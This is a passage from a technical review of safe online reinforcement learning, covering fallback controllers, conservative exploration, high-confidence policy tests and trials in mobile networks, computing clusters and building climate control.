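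All these runs started with a trained critic. For the cloned policies, the researchers had trained $Q$ on the log for 100,000 steps to evaluate the clone. Performance still fell by 0.4 on average, so a critic trained offline does not reliably protect a good policy from SAC and similar algorithms. As in WSRL, the warm-up collected data without training the critic. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a critic that learns from the copy's own results until its predictions pass a check.

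Li, Ni and colleagues also use the regimes to decide what to preserve. They predict that methods built around the pretrained policy, such as warm-up data or penalties, will work best if that policy is better than the log. If the log is better, they expect reusing it to work best, perhaps after resetting the networks to random weights. If the two are about equal, either approach should work. They classed two scores as equal when a statistical test put them within 0.05 of each other.

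The prediction was right in 24 of the 32 combinations where the policy was better and in 19 of the 23 where the log was better. It was right in only two of the eight combinations where the two were about equal, although most of the differences there were small. Average scores also don't measure how many different situations the log covers, as the researchers acknowledge.

A faithful copy of a single rule belongs in the "about equal" group, since the rule produced the log. In that group, combining penalties with the old log gave the smallest drop, −0.035, and the largest improvement, 0.646. This supports keeping the rule's log in the replay buffer and the actor close to the copy. The small drop is less reassuring because at least half of the eight combinations began with policies that scored below 0.1, so their scores could hardly fall.

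A cloned policy can also perform worse than the average in its log. On one Hopper dataset that mixes runs from a mediocre policy and an expert, the log's average score was 0.648 and the clone scored 0.556. An operator's log may contain a similar mixture if it covers an old rule and its replacement. Resetting the networks helped in some of these cases, but in a live system it would have a random policy handle real requests. The engineers can instead fix the copy before reinforcement learning begins, either by cloning only the better rule's decisions or by running that rule on the logged states to get consistent decisions.

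## Returning control to the default policy, and limits on loss

Copying the default policy, training the critic first and releasing the actor slowly all make a harmful update less likely, but they don't limit the harm if one happens. Engineers can prove that the shortest-queue rule drains the queues from any starting point, provided the servers have spare capacity. They can't prove this of the frozen copy, which has only learned to imitate the rule, especially in states missing from its log. Mao and colleagues raise this objection to methods that build safe behaviour into a neural network, and instead keep the rule as a separate program that takes over when the system enters an unsafe state.

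### Training wheels

The "training wheels" design adds a safety condition, a fallback policy and a penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The load balancer is safe in the long run if requests arrive more slowly than the servers can process them. It can't observe these rates directly, so the safety condition uses the length of the longest queue. If requests arrive too fast, some queue eventually passes any threshold, and a threshold of 100 requests detects the problem fairly early. The fallback policy then sends each request to the shortest queue, without duplicates. It keeps control until every queue is empty, because if it returned control at 99 requests, the learner's next decision could trigger it again.

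The penalty changes the reward to

$$r_t = -(\tau_t - \tau_{t-1})\,(M_t + \beta F_t)$$

where $F_t$ is 1 while the fallback is in control and 0 otherwise. Mao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 500, so time under the fallback counts as if 500 more requests were waiting. In the earlier example, 5 milliseconds with 40 unfinished requests gave a reward of −200. Under the fallback, the reward is −2,700.

The penalty is necessary because a learner that starts with random decisions does worse than the shortest-queue rule it falls back to. Suppose an average of 400 requests wait under the learner and 150 under the rule. Without the penalty, the quickest way to a better score is to overload a queue so that the rule takes over, and the learner gets stuck doing this instead of improving. With the penalty, the rule's 150 requests count as 650, so the learner scores better by staying in control. A copied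 policy has less to gain from triggering the rule, but its exploration noise can still make it slightly worse than the rule, so it needs the penalty too.

Mao and colleagues tested the design on ten simulated servers, with a learner that started from random decisions. They changed the workload three times without warning, first making small requests more common, then doubling the arrival rate, and finally shuffling the servers' speeds. Each time, the learner's policy soon pushed a queue past 100 requests and the fallback took over. While the learner adapted, the longest queue stayed below 300 requests and the response time below 100 milliseconds. On the two workloads for which they compared policies, the learned policy's response times were 9.8 and 11.5 per cent lower than those of the best fixed rule.

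Without the fallback, the same kind of learner collapsed within the first 1 per cent of training, and its queues grew without limit. With the fallback, response times during this early period rarely exceeded 100 milliseconds, though the learner still broke the safety condition regularly. The fallback therefore limits how bad each failure becomes. Starting from a good copy of the default policy should also make failures less frequent, but the experiment didn't combine the two methods.

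A learner with training wheels can perform worse than the fallback for short periods, because the system switches to the fallback only after the learner has built up a queue of 100 requests, which the shortest-queue rule would probably have avoided. Mao and colleagues' statement that such a learner never performs worse than the fallback is therefore too strong over short periods.

They also prove that the safety condition need not rule out the best policy. If the best policy for the original problem never enters the forbidden states, it remains the best when entering them carries an infinite penalty. A threshold that is too low violates this assumption. The simulated servers' speeds ranged from 0.15 to 1.05, so the fastest could clear seven requests in the time the slowest needed for one. With a threshold of 5, the fallback would forbid some queues that the best policy might use. Even a threshold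 of 100 meets the assumption only approximately, because a long enough burst of random arrivals can fill the queues under any policy. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

The fallback also controls how much the learner explores. If the fallback takes over after going unused for 500,000 decisions, traffic has probably changed. The weight of the entropy bonus then rises by 1 with each violation, up to 10, and falls by 0.0001 with every decision. Increasing exploration this way is debatable on a live system, because it adds randomness when the system is already under strain and may itself trigger the fallback. Mao and colleagues set these numbers by hand and doubt that they would suit other systems.

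### Choosing the trigger and the fallback

Queues in the simulation grew well past 100 before the fallback brought them down, so the trigger must be stricter than the real limit. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) builds in this margin by switching to a certified controller before the system reaches the edge of the set of states in which that controller can keep it safe. As the system nears the edge, the learner's actions gradually blend with the controller's, which makes the final switch less abrupt.

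The fallback must recover from whatever state the learner leaves behind. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested this on a simulated two-legged robot by varying only the quality of the recovery controller, with ten runs for each version. With controllers below a certain level of competence, the robot had about three times as many falls as with ordinary PPO, which had no recovery controller, and earned almost no reward. A poor fallback can therefore be worse than none, because it takes over when the system most needs good decisions. For the load balancer, engineers could start a simulator with queues of 100 to 300 requests and check that the fallback drains them.

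A controller can check each action before carrying it out, instead of waiting for a bad state. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats an action as safe if the fallback could keep the system safe starting from any state the action might lead to. This requires a model of everything that affects safety and a fallback supplied in advance.

Not every system has such a fallback policy that is guaranteed to be safe; Mao and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its method on simulated driving, but its theory assumes that a safe action is always available. Training wheels suit systems where decisions are frequent and the effects of a bad one fade, as when queues drain. Sometimes a fixed limit on the action is enough, such as the ban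 on thermostat settings below 17°C in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025).

### Overriding or blending the learner's actions

The shortest-queue fallback does nothing until the system is in trouble. Joint imitation and reinforcement learning (JIRL), the method of Dey and colleagues, compares the learner with the default policy at every step. It carries out the learner's action only if

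$$\prod_{i=t-k}^{t} \pi_\theta(a^b_i \mid s_i) > C \prod_{i=t-k}^{t} \rho_i$$

Here $a^b_i$ is the default policy's action, and $\rho_i$ is the randomness of the learner's policy plus the distance between its average action and the default's. The learner therefore gains control when its policy gives the default's actions a high probability and has fairly little randomness. The constant $C$ sets how strict the test is.

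The rule covers several steps because small differences can add up. In early driving tests, the learner steered the car off the road so gradually that no single action differed much from the default. For the walking robot, including more past steps reduced baseline regret but also slowed learning considerably.

On three simulated tasks, Dey and colleagues compared JIRL with a more familiar approach, which is to copy the default policy and continue with on-policy training. They used PPO or its forerunner, trust region policy optimization, whichever did better. The table gives the average baseline regret over five runs:

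| Task | Copying, then on-policy training | JIRL | JIRL after the learner gained full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 37,290 | 3,467 | 0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 60,744 | 2,863 | 0 |
| Two-legged walking | 33,039 | 16,814 | 16,616 |

JIRL had lower regret on all three tasks, by a factor of 2 to 21. On the walking task, though, almost 99 per cent of its regret came after the learner had gained full control. The comparison with the default policy protected the robot only while that policy was making some of the decisions, so an operator shouldn't remove the default policy as soon as the learner appears ready.

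The method also worked on a small real car. After 45 minutes of training, the average lap time had fallen from 13.5 to 9.4 seconds. In a driving simulator, however, the learner did not improve on a highly optimised default policy.

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, blend the two actions instead of choosing between them:

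$$a(s) = \beta(s)\, a_{\text{safe}}(s) + (1-\beta(s))\, a_{\text{learner}}(s)$$

The weight $\beta(s)$ is the output of a small network and starts close to 1 in every state. If the safe timeout is 50 milliseconds, the learner proposes 90 milliseconds, and $\beta$ is 0.9, the system uses 54 milliseconds. Training adjusts $\beta$ to raise the critic's prediction for the blended action. Rarely visited states contribute little to this training, so the safe controller should keep most of the control there. This is not guaranteed, because one network sets $\beta$ for all states and the critic can be wrong about any of them.

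The safe controller in these experiments is a model predictive controller. It uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead within fixed safety limits, carries out the first step, and then plans again. The learner is SAC. Tian and colleagues counted the failures in the first 100 training runs on four simulated tasks:

| Method | Blood sugar, one hormone | Blood sugar, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Balancing a pole |
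|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Residual policy learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive blend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Residual policy learning started from the same safe controller but failed several times on every task, because nothing limited its corrections in unfamiliar states. The blend had no failures, and after training it outperformed the safe controller.

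The blend's safety depends on the safe controller's model. In the one-hormone task, Tian and colleagues changed two properties of the simulated patient without updating the model. Moderate errors caused no failures, but with the largest errors, all of the first 100 runs failed. The safe controller caused these failures by acting on a misleading model.

Blending, like residual policy learning, works only when the action is a number. Even then, the average of two sensible timeouts may suit neither light nor heavy traffic. Q2RL avoids this by choosing one action instead of averaging, but it chooses using learned predictions, which can be wrong just when the system needs protection.

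### Learning from data that the fallback produced

PPO is on-policy, so it cannot directly use the decisions that the fallback makes instead of the actor. If Mao and colleagues treated these decisions as the actor's, the actor would get credit for draining queues that it had filled. They therefore leave them out of training. This can waste much of the data after a change in traffic, when the fallback is in control for long periods.

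The rescue also makes the learner's earlier bad decisions appear less harmful. Suppose a needless duplicate pushes a queue to 100 requests. Without the fallback, the backlog would add 50,000 units of waiting time, but the fallback limits this to 5,000. Only the smaller figure enters the learner's training data. That figure is accurate as long as the fallback stays in place, but a policy trained on it may take too many risks once the engineers remove the fallback.

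The critic's warm-up data should include the fallback to the default policy, with the same trigger and penalty that later training will use. If the engineers add the penalty only when they start training the actor, the critic's predictions will be too high in every state that might lead to a fallback.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that estimates whether a proposed action is more dangerous than following a backup policy. If it is, the backup policy takes over, but the learner's data show the run ending at that point with a reward of −1. Because the data leave out the benefit of the rescue, they train the learner to avoid needing one. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, including PPO, can learn from these data.

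SAILR's guarantee covers the final policy running without the backup. Suppose training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one for the altered problem. The final policy's probability of entering an unsafe state then exceeds the backup policy's by at most $\varepsilon$, with later entries counting for less. If every reward is between 0 and 1, its return falls short of the best policy's by at most

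$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $P = 0.01$, the first term is 2, out of a maximum return of 100. With $P = 0.5$ it is 100, so the bound says nothing. An intervention rule that is too cautious therefore keeps the system safe but may prevent the learner from finding a good policy. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard safe-learning methods.

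Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can learn from the fallback's decisions, but these don't show what the learner's rejected action would have done. Dey and colleagues make up the missing record. They pretend that the learner's action led to the same next state as the default's, and give it the lower reward

$$r - |r|\left(1 - e^{-\lVert a^b - a\rVert/\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the real reward was −10, the two actions differed by 0.05 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.05, the made-up reward is −16.3. The penalty shrinks smoothly to zero as the learner's action approaches the default's, which makes the default easier to imitate than a fixed penalty would. The made-up records can bias the learner against better actions, so the replay buffer needs to discard old records until the learner trains only on the real results of its own actions.

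### Limiting the total loss

Training wheels protect a particular quantity, such as queue length. An operator may also want to limit how much the service loses overall while it learns. Research on conservative exploration does this by requiring the learner's total reward to stay above a fixed share of the default policy's:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} r^b_i \qquad \text{for every } t$$

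*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem through the example of a company that wants to improve its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any time. The learner's allowance for experiments is the amount by which its total revenue so far exceeds 90 per cent of what the existing website would have earned.

Suppose the default policy earns 100 units a day and $\alpha$ is 5 per cent. The learner must then average at least 95 units a day. Each day under the default policy adds 5 units to the allowance, and a day that earns nothing uses 95. Nineteen days under the default policy therefore allow exactly one day that earns nothing. The total after those 20 days is 1,900, which is 95 per cent of the 2,000 the default policy would have earned.

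This allowance can grow while the actor is frozen and the critic trains, but only if the copy earns more than 95 units a day. A copy that earns 98 adds only 3 units a day to the allowance, so it needs 32 days to cover a single day in which it earns nothing.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the option that might be best, then calculates the lowest plausible total if it tries that option. If that total would break the limit, it uses the default instead. It assumes that an untested option may earn nothing, so in the example it uses the default for 19 days and can first try something new on day 20. As it gathers data, its estimates become less pessimistic and it can experiment more often.

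A simpler strategy is to run the default policy until the allowance covers the worst loss that learning is likely to cause, then learn freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret (the shortfall compared with always choosing the best option) by a factor that grows as $1/\alpha$. Alternating between the default and experiments adds only a fixed amount to the bound on regret. One long frozen stage is therefore a poor way to build an allowance, although it may still be needed to train the critic.

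The limit applies to the running total, so it still allows a disaster. After a year under the default policy, the allowance in the example is 1,825 units, enough for 19 consecutive days with no income. Under Dey and colleagues' definition of baseline regret, this would be a loss of 1,900, whatever the service had earned before. The operator can reduce the danger by capping the allowance or starting a new one each day, but either change makes experiments harder.

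The formula also works only with positive rewards. The load balancer's rewards are negative, and 95 per cent of −100 is −95, so the limit would require the learner to do better than the default from the start. The engineers could instead count the requests answered on time, or let the total waiting time exceed the default's by at most 5 per cent.

In Wu and colleagues' problem, choices don't affect later ones, whereas a bad decision on a load balancer leaves long queues behind. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that returning to the default policy may then not rebuild the allowance straight away, because the default would never have reached that state. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee the limit for the rewards actually received, since even the best policy can receive low rewards by chance. Their guarantee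 therefore applies to the expected reward of the policies used.

One algorithm keeps a range of plausible models of the system. Before each new policy takes over, the algorithm adds up the lowest expected rewards consistent with those models, and if the total is too low, it runs the default policy instead. In 100 runs on a simulated warehouse with room for six items, it never broke the limit on loss, whereas the same algorithm without the safeguard often did early in training.

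The load balancer doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, which are that the number of states is finite and that the system can reach every state from every other under any policy. A queue that grows forever breaks the second assumption. Even if a fallback kept each of the ten queues at 100 requests or fewer, there would be $101^{10}$ possible combinations of lengths, or about $10^{20}$, too many for the algorithm to learn about separately. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, proved a similar guarantee for continuous problems with runs of fixed length, and used the idea to design a general scheme for neural networks.

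A stricter limit applies to each run separately, so an allowance saved from good runs can't offset losses in bad ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents StepMix, an algorithm that mixes the default policy with one that explores more and gives the default a larger share when the results are uncertain. In the example, if the policies didn't affect each other, giving 5 per cent of each day's traffic to an untested policy would keep expected earnings at 95 or more, even if that policy earned nothing. The limit applies only to the expected reward in each run, so an unlucky run can still fall below it.

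### Testing a new policy before switching

Another way to limit the risk is to keep the current policy until there is strong evidence that a new one is at least as good. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. The method calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance and switches only if this bound is at least as high as a level chosen in advance, such as the default's average. Separate test data are essential because testing several policies on the same data makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If two bad policies each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10 per cent.

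The candidate hasn't run yet, so the test has to estimate its performance from another policy's runs. It multiplies each run's return by

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Importance sampling corrects for the change of policy by giving more weight to runs that the new policy would make more likely, but it becomes very noisy in long runs. If the new policy gives every action in a 100-step run a probability 10 per cent higher than the old policy did, that run gets a weight of almost 14,000. At two decisions a second, a day of load balancing has 172,800 steps, so the method is unusable for whole days. It also needs some randomness in the old policy, which the shortest-queue rule lacks.

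On a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, Thomas and colleagues needed about 900 runs to improve the policy with their strictest bound. A refinement that limits overfitting reduced this to 400. With a less strict bound based on resampling the data, they could find improvements on some tasks with as few as 50 runs. They allowed a 5 per cent chance of accepting a policy below the required level, but accepted one less than 0.6 per cent of the time.

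That chance applies to each update. In a correction, Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, gives the bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ updates as

$$\min\{1,\ k\delta\}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance allowed for each update. With $\delta = 0.05$ and an update every night, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 days. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent for a year, the engineers would have to allow only about 0.014 per cent for each update, which requires much stronger evidence. An actor that changes with every batch is therefore a poor fit for this test. The engineers can instead test an occasional snapshot and leave the current policy in charge until the snapshot passes.

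They can also avoid importance sampling by running the snapshot on a small, separate part of the system. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests the difference between the new policy and the default, using a lower bound of the form

$$\hat{D} - z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\hat D$ is the estimated improvement, $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation across observations, $n$ the number of observations, and $z$ is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. If the estimated improvement is 2 and the standard deviation is 40, the bound is −0.08 with 1,000 observations and +0.02 with 1,100. The engineers would keep the default in the first case and could switch in the second. The observations have to be independent, which neighbouring requests in the same queue are not.

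**Baseline bootstrapping** decides separately for each action in each state whether to follow the default policy. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) count how often each action appears in the log. Where an action is rare, the new policy keeps the default's probability for it. The new policy gives the remaining probability to the best of the well-tested actions.

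Suppose the cloned policy chooses server A with probability 0.90, B with 0.07 and C with 0.03, and the log has enough examples of A and B but not of C. The new policy still chooses C with probability 0.03, and chooses the better of A and B with probability 0.97. If the log came from the shortest-queue rule without added randomness, it would have no examples of servers the rule did not choose, and the cloned policy would give those servers zero probability. The new policy would then be identical to the rule.

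This limits changes more selectively than a KL penalty, which discourages them even where there are plenty of data. The formal guarantee is weak, however. With probability $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return falls below the default's by at most

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\ -\ \text{estimated improvement}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples that an action needs, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Take ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Even if $N$ is a million, the first term is 0.21, so the new policy must look at least that much better before the formula rules out a loss. Laroche and colleagues found that the method worked much better in practice than this suggests. On small simulated problems, it beat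 earlier methods both on average and in the worst runs.

### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What it limits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Training wheels (Mao and colleagues) | Time spent in unsafe states | The fallback can recover from any state the learner reaches, and the servers have enough capacity |
| SAILR (Wagener and colleagues) | Chance that the final policy enters an unsafe state | The backup policy is itself safe from the start, and training nearly solves the altered problem |
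| Conservative UCB (Wu and colleagues) | Loss of total expected reward | Choices don't affect later rewards, and each option's average reward stays the same |
| Conservative exploration (Garcelon and colleagues) | Loss of total expected reward | Finite states, all reachable from one another, and a system that doesn't change |
| StepMix (Li, Huang and colleagues) | Loss of expected reward in each run | Finite states, separate runs with the same starting state, and a safe default or a large log from one |
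| High-confidence improvement (Thomas and colleagues) | Chance of accepting a policy below a set level | Future runs resemble past ones, and the old policy sometimes took the new one's actions |
| Baseline bootstrapping (Laroche and colleagues) | Chance of a loss above a stated size | Finite states, known default probabilities, and a system that doesn't change |

JIRL is missing from the table because it has no limit on baseline regret. Dey and colleagues explain that no method can have one without assumptions about the system or the default policy.

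A sudden change in traffic would undermine most of these guarantees. If arrivals double the day after a snapshot passes its test, the test result is a poor guide to how the snapshot will now perform, and an allowance based on the default's old earnings is out of date. Training wheels still work, because they respond to the current queues. But if the new load exceeds the servers' total capacity, the operator has to add servers or turn some requests away.

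## Results from networks, computing clusters and buildings

Researchers have applied parts of the schedule to mobile networks, computing clusters and heating systems. The trials took place, from most to least realistic, in real operation, on testbeds or in simulation. In real operation, people depend on the system while the learner controls it. A testbed has real equipment but artificial users, so mistakes harm nobody. A simulation is entirely software, although its workload may come from a real service's records.

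### OnSlicing: a mobile network on a testbed

A mobile operator can divide one physical network into several virtual ones, called slices, and run a different service on each. The operator promises a level of performance for each slice in a service-level agreement, and wants to keep these promises with as few resources as possible. In *OnSlicing*, Liu, Choi and Han (2021) trained a separate learner for each slice on their own working network.

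The testbed had three smartphones in a shielded cage, a 4G and a 5G base station, a switch, and computers running the rest of the network. Apps on the phones generated requests to match traffic records from an Italian operator. The first slice carried augmented reality with a promised average delay of 500 milliseconds, the second carried video at 30 frames per second, and the third carried remote-control messages with 99.999 per cent reliability.

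Each decision covered 15 minutes of network time and set ten quantities, including radio bandwidth, processor share and memory. The reward was the negative of the resources used. A separate cost measured how far the slice fell short of its promise:

$$c_t = 1 - \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{p_t}{P},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the measured performance and $P$ is the promised level. Video at 20 frames per second has a cost of 0.33. The agreement allowed an average cost of 5 per cent over a day of 96 decisions, or 4.8 in total.

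The default policy was a set of rules that Liu and colleagues had already tuned, by searching for the fewest resources that kept each promise at each level of traffic. They logged the rules' decisions and cloned them with the squared-error loss. From the same kind of log, they trained a second network to predict the total cost that the rules would incur over the rest of the day. This network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The rules take over for the rest of the day as soon as

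$$\sum_{m=0}^{t} c_m + \mu + \eta\,\sigma \ \ge\ T\, C_{\max}$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions in a day, $C_{\max}$ is the agreed limit and $\eta$ sets the safety margin. Suppose the cost so far is 3.8, and the rules would probably add 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $\eta = 1$ the left side is 4.6, so the learner stays in control. With $\eta = 2$ it is 4.8, and the rules take over. The training-wheels load balancer reacts to a queue that is already long, whereas this condition is meant to trigger while the rules can still keep the day's total within the limit.

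Like a warmed-up critic, the cost predictor learns the results of a fixed policy before online training starts. But it only controls the fallback and isn't used to update the actor. PPO also needs a critic that predicts the learner's own rewards, and Liu and colleagues don't describe training that critic in advance or freezing the actor for a period.

During online training, the learner maximised its reward minus a penalty $\lambda c_t/T$. The weight $\lambda$ rose when the average cost exceeded the limit and fell when the cost was below the limit. Liu and colleagues chose PPO over DDPG because they expected DDPG's less steady performance to trigger the fallback too often. Like Mao and colleagues, they excluded the rules' decisions from the training data. They used a predicted value for the rest of the learner's return at handover.

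An unprotected learner with a fixed penalty had shown why these measures were necessary. It broke the agreements more than 30 per cent of the time during online learning, and for about the first 20,000 decisions it also used more resources than the rules. At one decision every 15 minutes, that is almost seven months. The next table shows averages over the whole online learning period for OnSlicing and three altered versions:

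| Version | Resources used | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full OnSlicing | 29.07 per cent | 0.06 per cent |
| Fallback only after the limit is passed | 30.81 per cent | 0.33 per cent |
| No fallback | 29.64 per cent | 2.94 per cent |
| Large random errors in the cost predictor | 52.91 per cent | 1.03 per cent |

The system had less than a fifth as many violations when it predicted the cost as when the rules took over only after the cost had passed the limit. The prediction has to be reasonably accurate, though. When it had large random errors, the system used about as many resources as the rules do, which suggests that the rules were in control most of the time, but it still had 17 times as many violations as the full version.

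OnSlicing's best-known result, a 61.3 per cent saving in resources, comes from a test after learning had finished:

| Method after learning | Resources used | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| OnSlicing | 20.19 per cent | 0 |
| OnRL, which learns from scratch with the rules as backup | 23.08 per cent | 15.40 per cent |
| The rules | 52.18 per cent | 0 |
| Optimisation with a mathematical model of the network | 59.04 per cent | 3.13 per cent |

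During learning, the average saving was about 44 per cent compared with the rules' figure in this test. The rules had no violations, so a violation rate of 0.06 per cent is a small loss of reliability compared with the default policy.

No version removes only the cloning. The version without a fallback had far fewer violations than the unprotected learner, but it differed in both its starting policy and its adjustable penalty, and either could explain the improvement.

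The slices sometimes request more of a resource than the network has, and one ablation compared ways of adjusting the actor's choices to fit. Scaling every request down reduced resource use to 18.2 per cent but caused violations 3.66 per cent of the time. OnSlicing adjusts each request with a neural network designed to preserve the slice's performance, which used 20.2 per cent and caused no violations. Engineers who clone a default policy therefore also need to check any software that alters its decisions before they take effect.

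The testbed compressed each 15-minute decision into about five seconds, and the learners usually converged in fewer than 100,000 decisions. That is at most six days on the testbed, but it could be almost three years on a network that changes its settings every 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learning on an operator's network could take weeks or months, and rely on the cloned policy to make the wait acceptable.

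### DL2: a scheduler for a computing cluster

Companies train neural networks on shared clusters of servers, and a scheduler decides how much of the cluster each training job gets. *DL2* (Peng, Bao and colleagues, 2019) replaced a standard scheduler with a learned one. The researchers tested it on a testbed of 13 servers with 30 jobs and in a simulation of 500 servers with 200 jobs. The jobs' arrival times and lengths followed scaled-down patterns from 75 days of a production cluster's records.

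Each job needs workers, which do the calculations, and parameter servers, which store the network being trained. At each step, the scheduler adds a worker, a parameter server or one of each to one job, then uses the updated allocation to select the next step. It continues until it runs out of resources or selects the option to stop. Each step has few options, which makes both cloning and exploration easier.

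The default policy was dominant resource fairness, a common rule that balances jobs according to the resource each one uses most heavily. Peng and colleagues cloned its decisions by passing over the log hundreds of times. They then trained the network on the cluster with an actor-critic method, using the reward

$$r_t = \sum_i \frac{t_i}{E_i}$$

where $E_i$ is the number of passes over its data that job $i$ needs and $t_i$ is the number it completed in the latest time slot. A job that completes 5 of its 100 passes adds 0.05. The time a job takes to finish would be a more natural score, but it might arrive hundreds of decisions too late to be useful.

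On the testbed, the trained scheduler improved average completion time by 44.1 per cent over the rule it had copied. It was also 17.5 per cent better than Optimus, a scheduler that relies on a hand-built model of job speeds, and 37.9 per cent better than a learner trained only in simulation.

Peng and colleagues also compared learning with and without cloning. The network needed hundreds of online updates to match the default rule without cloning, but with cloning it came close within tens of updates on the log, before it controlled anything. The production records use 20-minute time slots, so at one update per slot, 300 online updates would take just over four days, during which the cluster would run a scheduler worse than the default rule.

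These learning curves come from separate validation jobs. They show how good the policy was at each point but not how long the jobs it learned from had to wait, so the baseline regret cannot be calculated from them.

DL2 had no frozen-actor stage, critic warm-up or fallback, but it did have a rule against obvious mistakes. For example, if a job had several workers but no parameter server, the system overrode the network's choice with a probability of 40 per cent and added the missing server.

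Replacing the critic with a running average of past rewards made completion times 21.1 per cent longer. The critic therefore helped even without a warm-up, but this test did not measure when its training should start. Removing the exploration methods increased completion times by 28.8 per cent, and removing the replay buffer increased them by 39.6 per cent.

Peng and colleagues repeated the simulation, copying first a first-come, first-served rule and then one that favours the job closest to finishing. Online learning still improved on the copied rule both times, by 41.3 per cent in the second case.

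### Heating and cooling in occupied buildings

The evidence from real operation comes from buildings. They suit such trials because a bad decision usually makes a room uncomfortable rather than dangerous, and because existing controllers leave long logs.

Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020), in *Gnu-RL*, controlled the cooling of a university conference room for three weeks in June 2019. Their actor was a model predictive controller, or planner, built around a simple model of the room:

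$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B_u u_t + B_d d_t$$

Here $x$ is the temperature, $u$ the flow of cool air, and $d$ the outside influences, such as the weather and the number of people. Every 15 minutes, the planner chooses the airflow that best balances comfort and energy. Only $A$, $B_u$ and $B_d$ change during training, so the actor has far fewer weights than a neural network.

Cloning set these values by minimising

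$$\sum_t \lambda \left\lVert x_{t+1} - \hat x_{t+1}\right\rVert^2 + \left\lVert u_t - \hat u_t\right\rVert^2$$

The hats mark the planner's own predictions and actions. The first term trains the planner to predict the room's behavior from the log, and the second trains it to act like the old controller. With a larger $\lambda$, the copy depends less on the old controller's choices, which is useful if those choices were poor. The old controller often missed its target temperature, so Chen and colleagues selected 20 days on which it had worked reasonably well and tested the copy on 13 similar days from the following year.

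In a simulated office, they also tried fitting the model to temperatures alone. Its predictions were typically off by only 0.15°C, but the resulting controller consistently supplied too little heat. A copy of the default policy should therefore pass a test of its actions as well as its predictions.

Chen and colleagues recognised the problem that the frozen-actor stage addresses. A learned advantage gives the least noisy updates, but the critic has to learn it first, and the controller had to work well from the first day. They suggest a compromise:

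$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - V^{\pi_0}(x_t)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old controller. Engineers can learn its value function from the log, without waiting for new data. This removes much of the variation due to weather and working hours. Errors in $V^{\pi_0}$ add noise but no bias, even after the actor has moved away from the old controller.

In the real room, the planner updated its parameters at midnight each day. It kept the old controller's limits on airflow, and the building's existing control loop still moved the damper. The setup had no frozen-actor stage and no fallback to the old controller.

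The room needed 82.8 kilowatt-hours of cooling, 16.7 per cent less than the estimated 99.4 under the old controller. That estimate adjusts data from the two previous Junes to the new conditions, so it is less reliable than running both controllers side by side. The typical temperature error was 1.0°F (0.6°C), down from 2.4°F and 2.7°F in those earlier Junes.

The daily records show that users were slightly worse off while the learner adjusted. In the first week it tended to overshoot the target temperature. In the second it consistently supplied too little cooling, and by the end of the third it tracked the target reasonably well. Without a frozen copy of the learner for comparison, we can't tell how much of the saving came from learning in the room and how much from the planner's design.

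The design mattered in simulation. Chen and colleagues gave a recurrent neural network the same training in three simulated buildings. After five simulated years of online learning, its best run approached the performance of an ordinary controller in only one building. The planner matched or beat the ordinary controller from the start in two of the three buildings.

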